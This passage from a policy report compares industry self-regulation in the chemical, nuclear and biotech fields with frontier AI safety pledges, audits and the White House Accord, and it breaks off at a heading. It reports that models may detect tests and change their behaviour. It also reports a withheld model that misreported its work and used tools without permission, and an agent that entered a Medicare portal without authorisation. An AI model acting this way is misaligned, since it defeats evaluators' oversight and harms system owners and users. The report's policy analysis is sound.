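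The same code seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. This may be because a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, while people downwind bear most of the harm from its routine emissions. Companies therefore had their own reasons to follow the code's advice on preventing explosions, but nobody penalised them for ignoring its advice on emissions.

The code also seems to have helped members' reputations. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. Companies could therefore get much of what they wanted from Responsible Care without reducing their emissions.

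### Why members free-ride

A code without sanctions creates two problems. Poor performers have a reason to join because membership makes them look like the other members, which economists call adverse selection. Members can also free-ride, leaving the expensive work to others while sharing the improved reputation. Nash, who studied codes run by trade associations, notes that even companies outside an association can get many of the benefits of its work.

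A member that considers only its own profit will comply if:

its share of the industry's benefit + (chance of detection × penalty) > cost of complying

Suppose complying costs a company $1 million and all members share the benefit equally. The table shows each member's share of a modest benefit and of a large one, such as avoiding an accident that could close every plant.

| Members | Share of a $5 million benefit | Share of a $50 million benefit |
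|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.25 million | $12.5 million |
| 27, as in INPO | $185,000 | $1.85 million |
| 160, as in Responsible Care | $31,000 | $313,000 |

With 27 members, complying is worthwhile only for the large benefit, and with 160 it is never worthwhile without a penalty. If each of the 160 would gain $31,000, the penalty would have to exceed about $1.9 million if inspectors caught half of those who did not comply, and $9.7 million if they caught one in ten.

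Companies do not benefit equally from their industry's good reputation. King and Lenox suggest that a giant such as DuPont has so much at stake in that reputation that it may work to protect it even if others free-ride. This helps explain which companies start codes, but they cannot clean up their competitors' factories.

### Outside auditors arrive

The chemical association eventually acted on the criticism that members were assessing their own compliance. An early draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that the association added a voluntary peer review in 1996 and announced compulsory certification by independent auditors in 2002. Certification began in 2005. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and must renew their certification every three years.

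The published version (2019) covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. The comparison is simple in principle:

effect of certification = change at members' plants − change at other plants

If emissions had fallen by 20 percent both at members' plants and elsewhere, for example, certification would have added nothing. The study found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect. These results cannot rule out a small benefit, but they are disappointing for a reform meant to fix the programme's main weakness.

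One reason may be that the auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, even if those goals were weak. Members may also have had little left to add beyond what the law required, because government rules covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988.

Weak penalties are the other likely reason. An audit raises the chance of detection, but this makes almost no difference if the penalty is close to zero. Audits seem to have helped elsewhere. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which found that certified facilities reduced pollution more than others. The Responsible Care audits were modelled on that standard, so it is not fully clear why the results differed.

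### Asilomar and research grants

In 1973 biologists in California showed that they could splice genes from different organisms and copy them in bacteria. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments, including some with genes from tumour viruses. Researchers largely complied, although no law required them to.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in February 1975 to decide how to resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside, and a few experiments should wait.

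The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the country's biological research, had already appointed an advisory committee, and the committee turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines. The NIH issued them in June 1976, 16 months after the meeting. Institutions had to set up their own biosafety committees, and the NIH could suspend or end a grant if researchers broke the rules. After a revision in 1978, the guidelines covered all recombinant DNA work at any institution that received NIH money for such research, including experiments that others funded.

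Scientists occasionally broke the rules. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, admitted using a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it, and said they had destroyed the results. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the required approval. He lost some of his federal grants, a penalty that scientists whose laboratories depended on the NIH had good reason to take seriously.

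A biotechnology company that took no NIH money faced no such penalty. Companies said they followed the guidelines, and the NIH later let them voluntarily submit projects for review, but it could not inspect or punish them. Congress considered more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 to extend the rules to everyone, but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines binding on all laboratories in the city in 1977. Elsewhere, there is little evidence of how well companies complied, because nobody had the power to check.

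The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments shows that a small scientific community can keep a promise without any threat to its funding, at least when the promise is short and narrow. Compliance with the permanent rules that followed depended much more on the threat of losing grants. No one knows whether the rules prevented any harm. The feared accidents did not happen, but further research suggested that most of the experiments had been safer than people thought, and the NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years.

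### Hundreds of AI codes

Marchant and Gutierrez compiled 634 AI soft-law programmes dating from 2001 to 2019, about 90 percent of them from 2017 or later. They used a scoping review, a broad search that maps what exists on a subject without testing whether it works. Gutierrez told the Carnegie Council (2021) that they looked for any programme governing AI, regardless of issue, institution or country. They sorted the results using up to 107 variables and themes. Governments created 36 percent of the programmes, so many were not self-regulation.

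Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* found that about 30 percent of programmes had a publicly disclosed means of enforcement or implementation. That count is generous, because an internal committee or a set of indicators qualified. The share with a penalty that would hurt a company must be smaller. Some programmes may have had private arrangements that the search could not find, but outsiders cannot rely on sanctions they don't know about.

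The survey cannot test Marchant's view that companies follow guidelines most readily when they benefit, because it records what the documents contain, not what companies did afterwards. Its coverage also ends three years before ChatGPT's release. The number of codes has kept growing, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a later dataset of more than 1,400 AI standards from four standards bodies. It warns that many of these efforts overlap or compete, which gives a company more chances to choose an undemanding one.

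### A voluntary framework becomes a requirement

A code can start without enforcement and acquire it later. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) traces how this happened in cybersecurity. In 2013 President Obama ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to write a framework for managing cyber risks. NIST published it in 2014 as voluntary guidance for companies that run infrastructure such as power grids, and Congress passed a law that year that kept the standards voluntary. The framework gave these companies a shared vocabulary and a flexible method.

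Federal agencies already had officials responsible for security and inspectors who audited them every year. In 2016 the government reorganised those audits around the framework's five functions, without a new law. In 2017, about three years after the framework was issued as guidance, President Trump ordered every agency to use it and report on its progress within 90 days. Agency heads were personally accountable, and a poor report could put the agency's technology budget at risk.

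Private companies had weaker incentives to adopt NIST's cybersecurity framework. Some adopted it to win government contracts, and states including Ohio and Utah gave companies with adequate security programmes a legal defence against lawsuits over data breaches. But the framework is still voluntary for private infrastructure, the sector NIST wrote it for.

Liu contrasts this with the Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary code from 2012. The administration drafted a bill in 2015 to make the code enforceable, but industry thought the draft was too strict, consumer groups thought it was full of loopholes, and no member of Congress would sponsor it. The government could order its own agencies to adopt a security framework, but it had no similar power over Facebook. Liu explains how voluntary rules can become binding but does not establish whether the cybersecurity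 framework reduced successful attacks.

### Conditions for success

Five conditions could explain why some codes worked better than others. None of these cases isolates the effect of one condition, so the ratings in the table are judgements.

| Condition | Present in | Missing or weak in | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions that cost something | INPO, NIH guidelines, cybersecurity rules for agencies | Responsible Care | Moderate |
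| Inspection | INPO, Responsible Care from 2005 | Responsible Care before 2005 | Mixed |
| A credible threat of law | INPO, recombinant DNA, Responsible Care | Consumer privacy code | Suggestive |
| Shared fate after an accident | INPO, Responsible Care | Cybersecurity framework | Good for starting a code, weak for complying with it |
| Few members | INPO | Responsible Care | Weak |

The evidence is strongest for sanctions, because several studies with comparison groups found no reduction in pollution under a code without them. Insurance rates, grants and budgets gave the other codes some force. The apparent fall in chemical accidents suggests that companies may not need a penalty to take precautions that protect their own property, though they need one most when the precautions benefit other people.

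Whether inspection works seems to depend on what inspectors examine and what happens if they find a problem. INPO's teams watch people run a reactor, and a bad grade has consequences. The chemical auditors checked management systems for an association that had no record of expelling a member for non-compliance. The inspections that Congress imposed on auditors after Enron did improve audits, and they were also backed by legal penalties.

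The threat of law is harder to assess. The chemical industry also expected stricter regulation after Bhopal, yet its members did not reduce pollution faster than other companies. The threat from the NRC was more specific, because the agency could close a particular plant within days, whereas Congress might take years to pass a law that would affect good and bad performers alike. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a co-chairman of the presidential commission on the disaster suggested a body like INPO for offshore drilling but insisted that it would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

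Disasters prompt companies to write codes. The nuclear and chemical industries each acted after an accident damaged the reputation of companies that had nothing to do with it. But the fear that follows a disaster can make companies care more about looking safe than becoming safer. Of the two industries, only nuclear gave its self-regulatory body much power over members.

The evidence that self-regulation works better in industries with few companies comes mainly from theory and a single industry, nuclear power. The effect of having few companies is also hard to separate from the effect of competition. When INPO began, most American power companies had local monopolies and could often recover their costs from customers, so a company that shut down a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to a rival. In a small but highly competitive industry, such as frontier AI, a company would have more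 to lose from being the only one to stop.

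## Do frontier AI companies keep their voluntary commitments?

Frontier AI companies have been quick to make safety promises, but it is hard to tell how well they keep them because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The most detailed study scored 16 companies on their commitments to the White House. It found public evidence that companies had kept, on average, just over half of their commitments.

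### What the companies promised

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes these commitments. The companies agreed to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also agreed to reward outsiders who reported flaws and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run a model without its safeguards. The other four commitments concern labels for AI-made sound and images, public reports on what each model can and cannot do, research on harm to society, and work on problems such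 as climate change.

The companies promised to start following their voluntary commitments immediately and to continue until regulations on the same issues came into force. But nobody created a way to monitor their compliance.

The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 had a clearer deadline. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names Amazon, Google, Samsung and Zhipu.ai among the 16 original signatories, and more organisations had joined by February 2025. Under the official text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a framework has to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and a company must not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the model's risk below them. However, each company chooses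 its own thresholds, so it could comply by choosing ones it never expects to reach.

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers had already agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly noted a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, though some of the three may have had no major model to share in those months. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". A government that has just negotiated a pledge has reasons to call it a success, so it is a poor judge of whether companies comply.

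Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first to publish detailed safety frameworks. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All three set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards were inadequate. They also described when they would test their models, typically during training and before and after release. On accountability, they said only that they intended to explore options such as oversight by outsiders or by a board, and such a commitment is hard to break.

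The newest of these pledges is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published that day, lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. By the next morning, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. Neither government explained the difference, although the Canadian page said the declaration was still open to new endorsements.

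| Pledge | Signatories | Main duties | Deadline | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Test models, share information, protect weights, report publicly | Immediate | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, later more | Publish a framework with thresholds, and stop if risks exceed them | February 2025 | None |
| Company frameworks | Each company separately | Test for dangerous capabilities, add safeguards or halt | Set by the company | Decided by the company |
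| Paris, November 2026 | 9 or 10 companies, 6 to 9 governments | Disclose risks, support outside testing, be able to shut models down | None | None |

The Paris text uses weaker language for more awkward duties. Developers "commit" to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms that can shut down a model, even during training and internal use. They commit to support independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. Signatories merely "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements for reporting serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A company that never reported an incident would struggle to comply with the spirit of that sentence, but it would not clearly have broken it.

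Companies can also choose which pledges to sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed it, and that the signatories had not agreed on any shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. Google and Meta do take part in a separate White House accord from September 2026, but only four companies (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed pledges at the White House, in Seoul and in Paris.

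The companies made their commitments quickly. The first White House commitments came about eight months after ChatGPT's release, a pace ratio of 0.7 to 1.3, compared with 1.7 to 3.3 for the American Bar Association's opinion. The Seoul signatories then had less than nine months to write their frameworks. Revision lag is therefore much shorter for pledges than for professional rules, partly because those who must follow the pledges can agree on a text without waiting for a court or 50 states to act.

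### Scoring the White House commitments

Researchers cannot directly check whether a company has kept a promise to "advance privacy", so Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each based on a phrase in the original document. The commitment on protecting weights, for example, became three indicators, covering cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

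They then searched the companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024, including blog posts, technical papers and safety frameworks. They ignored leaks and journalism, so each company controlled the evidence used to judge it. A company got a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363. The whole team discussed the other 117. Disagreement on about a quarter of the scores is a lot for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attributed much of it to the commitments' vague wording.

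| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 66.7% |
| Meta | 66.7% |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

Each indicator is worth 3.3 points, so OpenAI finished ahead of Anthropic by a single answer, and the order at the top means little. The gap between the leaders and the rest is more meaningful. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association for frontier safety, and they averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten. Apple signed a year later than the first group, so it had only about five months to publish anything before the cut-off.

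Responsible Care, by contrast, attracted the chemical industry's dirtier companies. The more careful AI companies may have joined the forum, or the forum may have made its members more careful. It may also have made them better at documenting their work, since it publishes technical reports partly meant to help members comply with voluntary commitments. The scores can't settle which explanation is right, or show that the commitments changed any company's conduct, because they come from a single date and there is no group of similar companies that refused to sign. For example, a company gets the point for red-teaming even if it would have done the same testing without the White House commitments.

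The answers to individual questions are more revealing than the totals.

| What a company had to show | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It reports uses for which its models are unsuitable | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It shares information on risks through an industry forum or similar body | 7 |
| Its red-teaming covers every risk listed in the commitments | 2 |
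| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| It gives its trust and safety team resources or authority | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| It helps citizens understand AI's nature and limits | 0 |

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to promote them. Far fewer could show that they had taken steps that cost money, reveal weaknesses or let someone delay a launch. OpenAI scored highest but got no point for reporting its model's limitations or for empowering its trust and safety team. Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, shared non-public information with the government through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

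Eight of the 16 companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce such content and so had nothing to label. That commitment is worth four of the 30 points. Without these automatic points, the average would fall from 53 to about 50 percent. A company with 11 points overall, including these four, would have met only 7 of the other 26 indicators, or 27 percent.

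The scoring was also generous because companies got credit for a helpful step even if they were doing something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Deciding whether Meta protects children on balance would have required a much larger study, and the commitment gave no guidance on how to make that judgement.

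### What a missing document proves

The lowest scores were for protecting model weights. Eleven companies got nothing, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with two points out of three. The average was 17 percent. (The body of the paper also gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it describes add up to the lower figure.)

It would be wrong to conclude that 11 companies left their models unguarded. Security is the subject on which a responsible company has the best reason to say little, because a detailed account of its defences would help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could therefore have kept the other seven perfectly and still scored badly. If its documents are truthful, its score depends on two things:

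public score = share of promises kept × share of those that it documents

A company that keeps 90 percent of its promises and documents 60 percent of those it keeps scores 54 percent. A much less safe company that keeps 60 percent and documents 90 percent of those gets the same score. Scores can also overstate compliance, because the researchers took companies' documents at face value, and a company can describe an excellent security programme that its engineers routinely ignore.

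Secrecy is a weaker excuse than it first appears, because at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three security indicators. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it had an insider-risk programme, and that fact alone seems unlikely to help an attacker. The low scores on rewards for reporting flaws are even harder to explain by secrecy, since a reward cannot attract reports if nobody knows about it. The average score there was 34 percent, and eight companies scored zero.

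Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they did on each item and what they changed as a result. These reports would take little effort and would show whether companies kept their commitments, which the study could not determine. Until companies publish them, a low score is best read as a failure to show compliance. That failure still matters because the public has to decide whether to trust a company without seeing inside it.

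### Can anyone tell whether a framework has been kept?

A company can also score well on compliance by promising very little, so it matters how demanding its promises are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) rates the frameworks that 12 developers published after the Seoul summit. A company that adopted every leading practice in its rivals' frameworks would score 54 percent, three times the median of about 18 percent.

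These percentages depend on a demanding scale, and a different panel of experts might have drawn up an easier one. The comparison between companies is more robust. At least one company has already adopted each of the practices that would together triple the median score, so they are feasible. The other 46 points on the scale are for things that no company had fully put in writing.

The vagueness reported in the study is a more serious problem than the low marks. The study describes commitments so loose that outsiders have difficulty predicting what a company would decide or telling afterwards whether it kept its word. A lawyer's duty of competence is also vague, but a disciplinary panel or a court eventually decides what it requires. When an AI company's framework requires "adequate" safeguards, the company itself decides whether they are adequate.

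Comparing the 12 frameworks with the number of Seoul signatories does not show how many companies missed the deadline. The researchers may have left a company out for other reasons, and their sample would not distinguish a framework published in late 2025 from one published on time. Publishing on time also does not prove much, because a company could meet the deadline with a few pages of vague intentions. The scores suggest that some came close to doing so.

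*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Outsiders must be able to see what an organisation did, and a competent body must be able to make the organisation explain itself and impose consequences. American regulation of medical devices passes, because the Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before a product goes on sale and can order a recall afterwards. The White House commitments provided partial information, but no body could make companies explain themselves or impose consequences. Rost considers voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design among six AI governance arrangements, but includes them because in practice they govern the most capable systems. The ratings are one person's judgements, as Rost acknowledges, though few people would dispute the low rating for voluntary commitments.

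Rost also raises a difficulty that the chemical and nuclear codes never faced: recent AI models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. A reactor's operators may take more care during an inspection, but the reactor itself does not respond to being inspected. If a company promises to halt when a model shows a dangerous capability, and the model holds back during an honest test, the company can keep its promise while the public is in no less danger than if it had broken it.

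### Promises that the promiser can rewrite

Revising a voluntary commitment quickly is an advantage only if the revision improves it. A revision can tighten a duty, loosen it or just clarify it, and a company that is free to fix a bad threshold in a week is also free to remove an inconvenient one.

The pledges to governments have changed several times since 2023, and none of the changes in the table loosened anything.

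| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | The White House commitments apply to models stronger than the company's own best model, instead of stronger than the best in the industry | Tighter for companies behind the leaders |
| By February 2025 | More organisations join the Seoul commitments | Same duties, more members |
| 10 November 2026 | The Dutch version of the Paris text adds verification to a list of urgent needs | Slightly clearer, with no new duty |

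The September 2023 change was important because, under the July wording, a company whose models trailed OpenAI's GPT-4 could have kept releasing them without the commitments ever applying. The White House fixed this in about two months. Colorado's rules committee, which meets quarterly, would have spent most of that time waiting for its next meeting.

But a government took part in each of these changes, and none came when a company was about to lose money by complying. Company frameworks are a harder test because the company can amend them alone. METR notes that the frameworks allow for updates as developers learn more about the risks and improve their tests. A framework might forbid the release of any model that gives amateurs "significant" help in making a biological weapon. If a new model scored just above that threshold, the company could add safeguards or hold the model back, but it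 would be much cheaper to redefine "significant" so that the model fell below it.

The redefinition might be correct. Companies wrote their first thresholds before they had much experience testing for these dangers. An early test might have consisted of written questions about virology, when the real obstacle for an amateur is laboratory skill. Keeping a bad threshold out of principle would hold back useful models and might miss dangerous ones. This is another instance of the Collingridge dilemma, and a company that admits its early guesses were wrong is behaving better than the computing society that did not update its code for a quarter of a century.

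Outsiders can learn more from when and how a company changes a threshold than from the change itself. They should ask whether the company changed it before or after seeing the new model's results, and whether an older model that failed the previous test would pass the new one. They also need the dated earlier version and a written reason for each change. A threshold that rises shortly after a model crosses it deserves suspicion even if the stated reason is good. California's bar also weakened some of its draft duties on AI, but it did so in public and before they applied to anyone. A lawyer facing discipline there also cannot change the rule before the hearing.

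Companies can also argue for flexibility on the grounds that a promise to stop makes little sense if rivals carry on, because the company loses its customers and the dangerous capability reaches the world anyway. This argument has some merit but is easy to exaggerate. Suppose four companies are each about to release a model with an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 7.8 percent, which falls to 5.9 percent if one company holds back. That company has removed about a quarter of the danger by itself, unless its customers move to a rival's model and make that one riskier.

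The argument would be more convincing if a company stated in advance what its rivals would have to do before it relaxed a threshold, and who would check that they had done it. Such a condition is still a commitment, because people can tell whether it has been met. If the company cites its rivals only after its own model has failed a test, the original promise was probably worth little.

### The model that OpenAI held back

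There is one good example of a company's standards stopping a product. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

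Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. In other respects it was better than earlier models, particularly at completing difficult tasks without human help.

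OpenAI gave up the launch of a more capable, nearly finished product because of its own researchers' tests, even though rivals release new models every few weeks. No law or regulator is known to have forced it to. This decision is evidence against the view that AI companies' safety standards are only for show.

One explanation is that the faults were bad for business as well as dangerous. Few businesses want an agent that lies about its work and uses tools without permission. Similarly, Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents at members' own plants but not pollution. A stronger test would be a model that customers loved but that endangered only strangers, for instance by giving slightly too much help to someone planning an attack.

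The delay also had limited consequences for OpenAI. Gangwar (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two further models the week before. It therefore still had new products to sell. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), and customers waited about a month longer than planned. A short delay like this is roughly what a safety standard should produce when a fault can be fixed, but it is little evidence of what OpenAI would do if a fix took two years.

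It is also unclear whether a public promise stopped the release. Safety frameworks deal mainly with dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons, while Jain's reasons concerned honesty and obedience. The case is therefore better evidence that OpenAI's internal release standards affect its decisions than that the Seoul commitments do. A company can also still run an unreleased model internally, where an agent that ignores limits can do damage. The Paris Call's promise of shutdown mechanisms that work during internal use is an improvement in that respect.

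The Journal called the decision a "rare case" of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Such cases may be rare because nearly every model deserved to pass, or because the standards were low. Companies may also have delayed or retrained other models without telling anyone, in which case their standards have more effect than the public record suggests. Outsiders could tell these possibilities apart if companies published the results of their release decisions, including the models they sent back for more work.

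### Telling governments about incidents

OpenAI was much slower to disclose what its models had already done. In June 2026 one of its agents got into a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

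The delay was at least nine weeks, if the breach happened at the end of June and OpenAI told the government at the start of September. It was at most about 16 and a half weeks, since The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) had reported the disclosure by 25 September. OpenAI did not cause all of the confusion, as emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also show delays in Canberra.

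The owner of a breached system needs to know in time to close the hole, find out what the intruder saw and warn the people affected. The pace ratio compares nine to 16 weeks with the speed of AI and comes out well below 1, but it doesn't measure whether the owner was told in time. Utah gives Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne cream, 24 hours to report a severe adverse event. OpenAI took at least 60 times as long to report that its agent had entered a national health system's portal.

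Medicare was not the only slow case. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 incidents in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Many companies would not have published so many embarrassing incidents, and it would be a pity if OpenAI looked worse for its candour than rivals that kept quiet. A company may need a few weeks to establish what an agent did, especially if nobody noticed at the time, but it can warn the victim on the first day and explain the details later.

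OpenAI may not have broken any written promise by waiting. In the White House commitments, companies promised the American government that they would share information on risks and attempts to get round safeguards. The commitments did not mention telling a foreign health ministry about a breach, or set a time limit for telling anyone. The Paris Call, which OpenAI signed on 9 November, refers to sharing "timely information" on serious cyber and AI control incidents but does not define "timely". Australia did not sign it. The day after OpenAI signed, the Australian government announced plans for a new regulator and compulsory reporting of AI breaches, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

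OpenAI's restraint over GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with its slowness over Medicare. A faulty product would have hurt its own customers within days of the launch, while the Australians could not complain about a breach they had not heard of. Two episodes at one company are thin evidence for a general rule, but they fit what happened in the chemical industry. They suggest that pledges most need exact wording where the people harmed may not know what happened. The signatories of the Paris Call could start by setting a deadline, in hours, for a company to warn the owner of any system its agent has broken into.

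## Would auditors, licences or law make AI companies' promises hold?

A deadline for reporting a breach helps only if somebody can tell when a company has missed it and can penalise the company. Voluntary commitments rarely provide for either. Outside auditors could check what companies do, licences could give engineers a reason to refuse unsafe work, and governments could penalise companies for breaking promises they have already made.

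### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the two-page text, under which companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. An internal team checks that those controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses them. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

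The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, although the Accord says governments may eventually turn its measures into law. In October the administration's AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

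The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. The dates come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The last column lists what each company can still decide for itself.

| Deadline | Commitment | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size and authority |
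| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whom to hire, what they examine and when they finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls | The controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | How strict they are |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | What to publish |

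The companies gave themselves only three months after signing the Accord to hire an auditor. But an auditor hired in December will arrive a month before the company's minimum standards are due, so it will have little to measure the company's controls against. If the auditor helps write the standards, it will later have to judge its own work. The board committee must also review compliance by the day the standards take effect, so its first review can cover plans but hardly any practice. The White House says only that the companies "will aim to" hold that meeting, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

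### Who may audit, and who pays

The Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Desai (2026) calls this a critical gap because two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. But the gap exists, since a company could satisfy the Accord by giving a narrow brief to a firm with no experience of frontier models.

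Anthropic published its own criteria for evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It looks for evaluators who have expertise in how tests of frontier models go wrong, hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. It has given a team from METR, the non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. It also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

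However, Anthropic pays Accenture, and an auditor paid by the company it audits has the same reason to be lenient as Enron's auditor had. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better.

The best evidence on this point comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.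 The reform changed several things at once, so the effect of payment alone is uncertain. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the safety of an AI model. But a common fund that assigns auditors would cost little to set up for six companies, and none of them would have to trust an auditor chosen by a rival.

Facebook's experience suggests that even a legally required audit can approve a company's controls despite a serious failure. From 2012 a Federal Trade Commission order required the company to have outside assessments of its privacy controls every two years, and Facebook hired PwC. PwC found the controls effective for the two years to February 2017, although the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of users and Facebook had known about the problem since late 2015. The Accord has no such legal order behind it.

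Government evaluators would remove the commercial conflict of interest but could bring a political one. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Government review can also be secretive. The administration kept its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models confidential, and in September advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to release it.

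### What METR could establish at Anthropic

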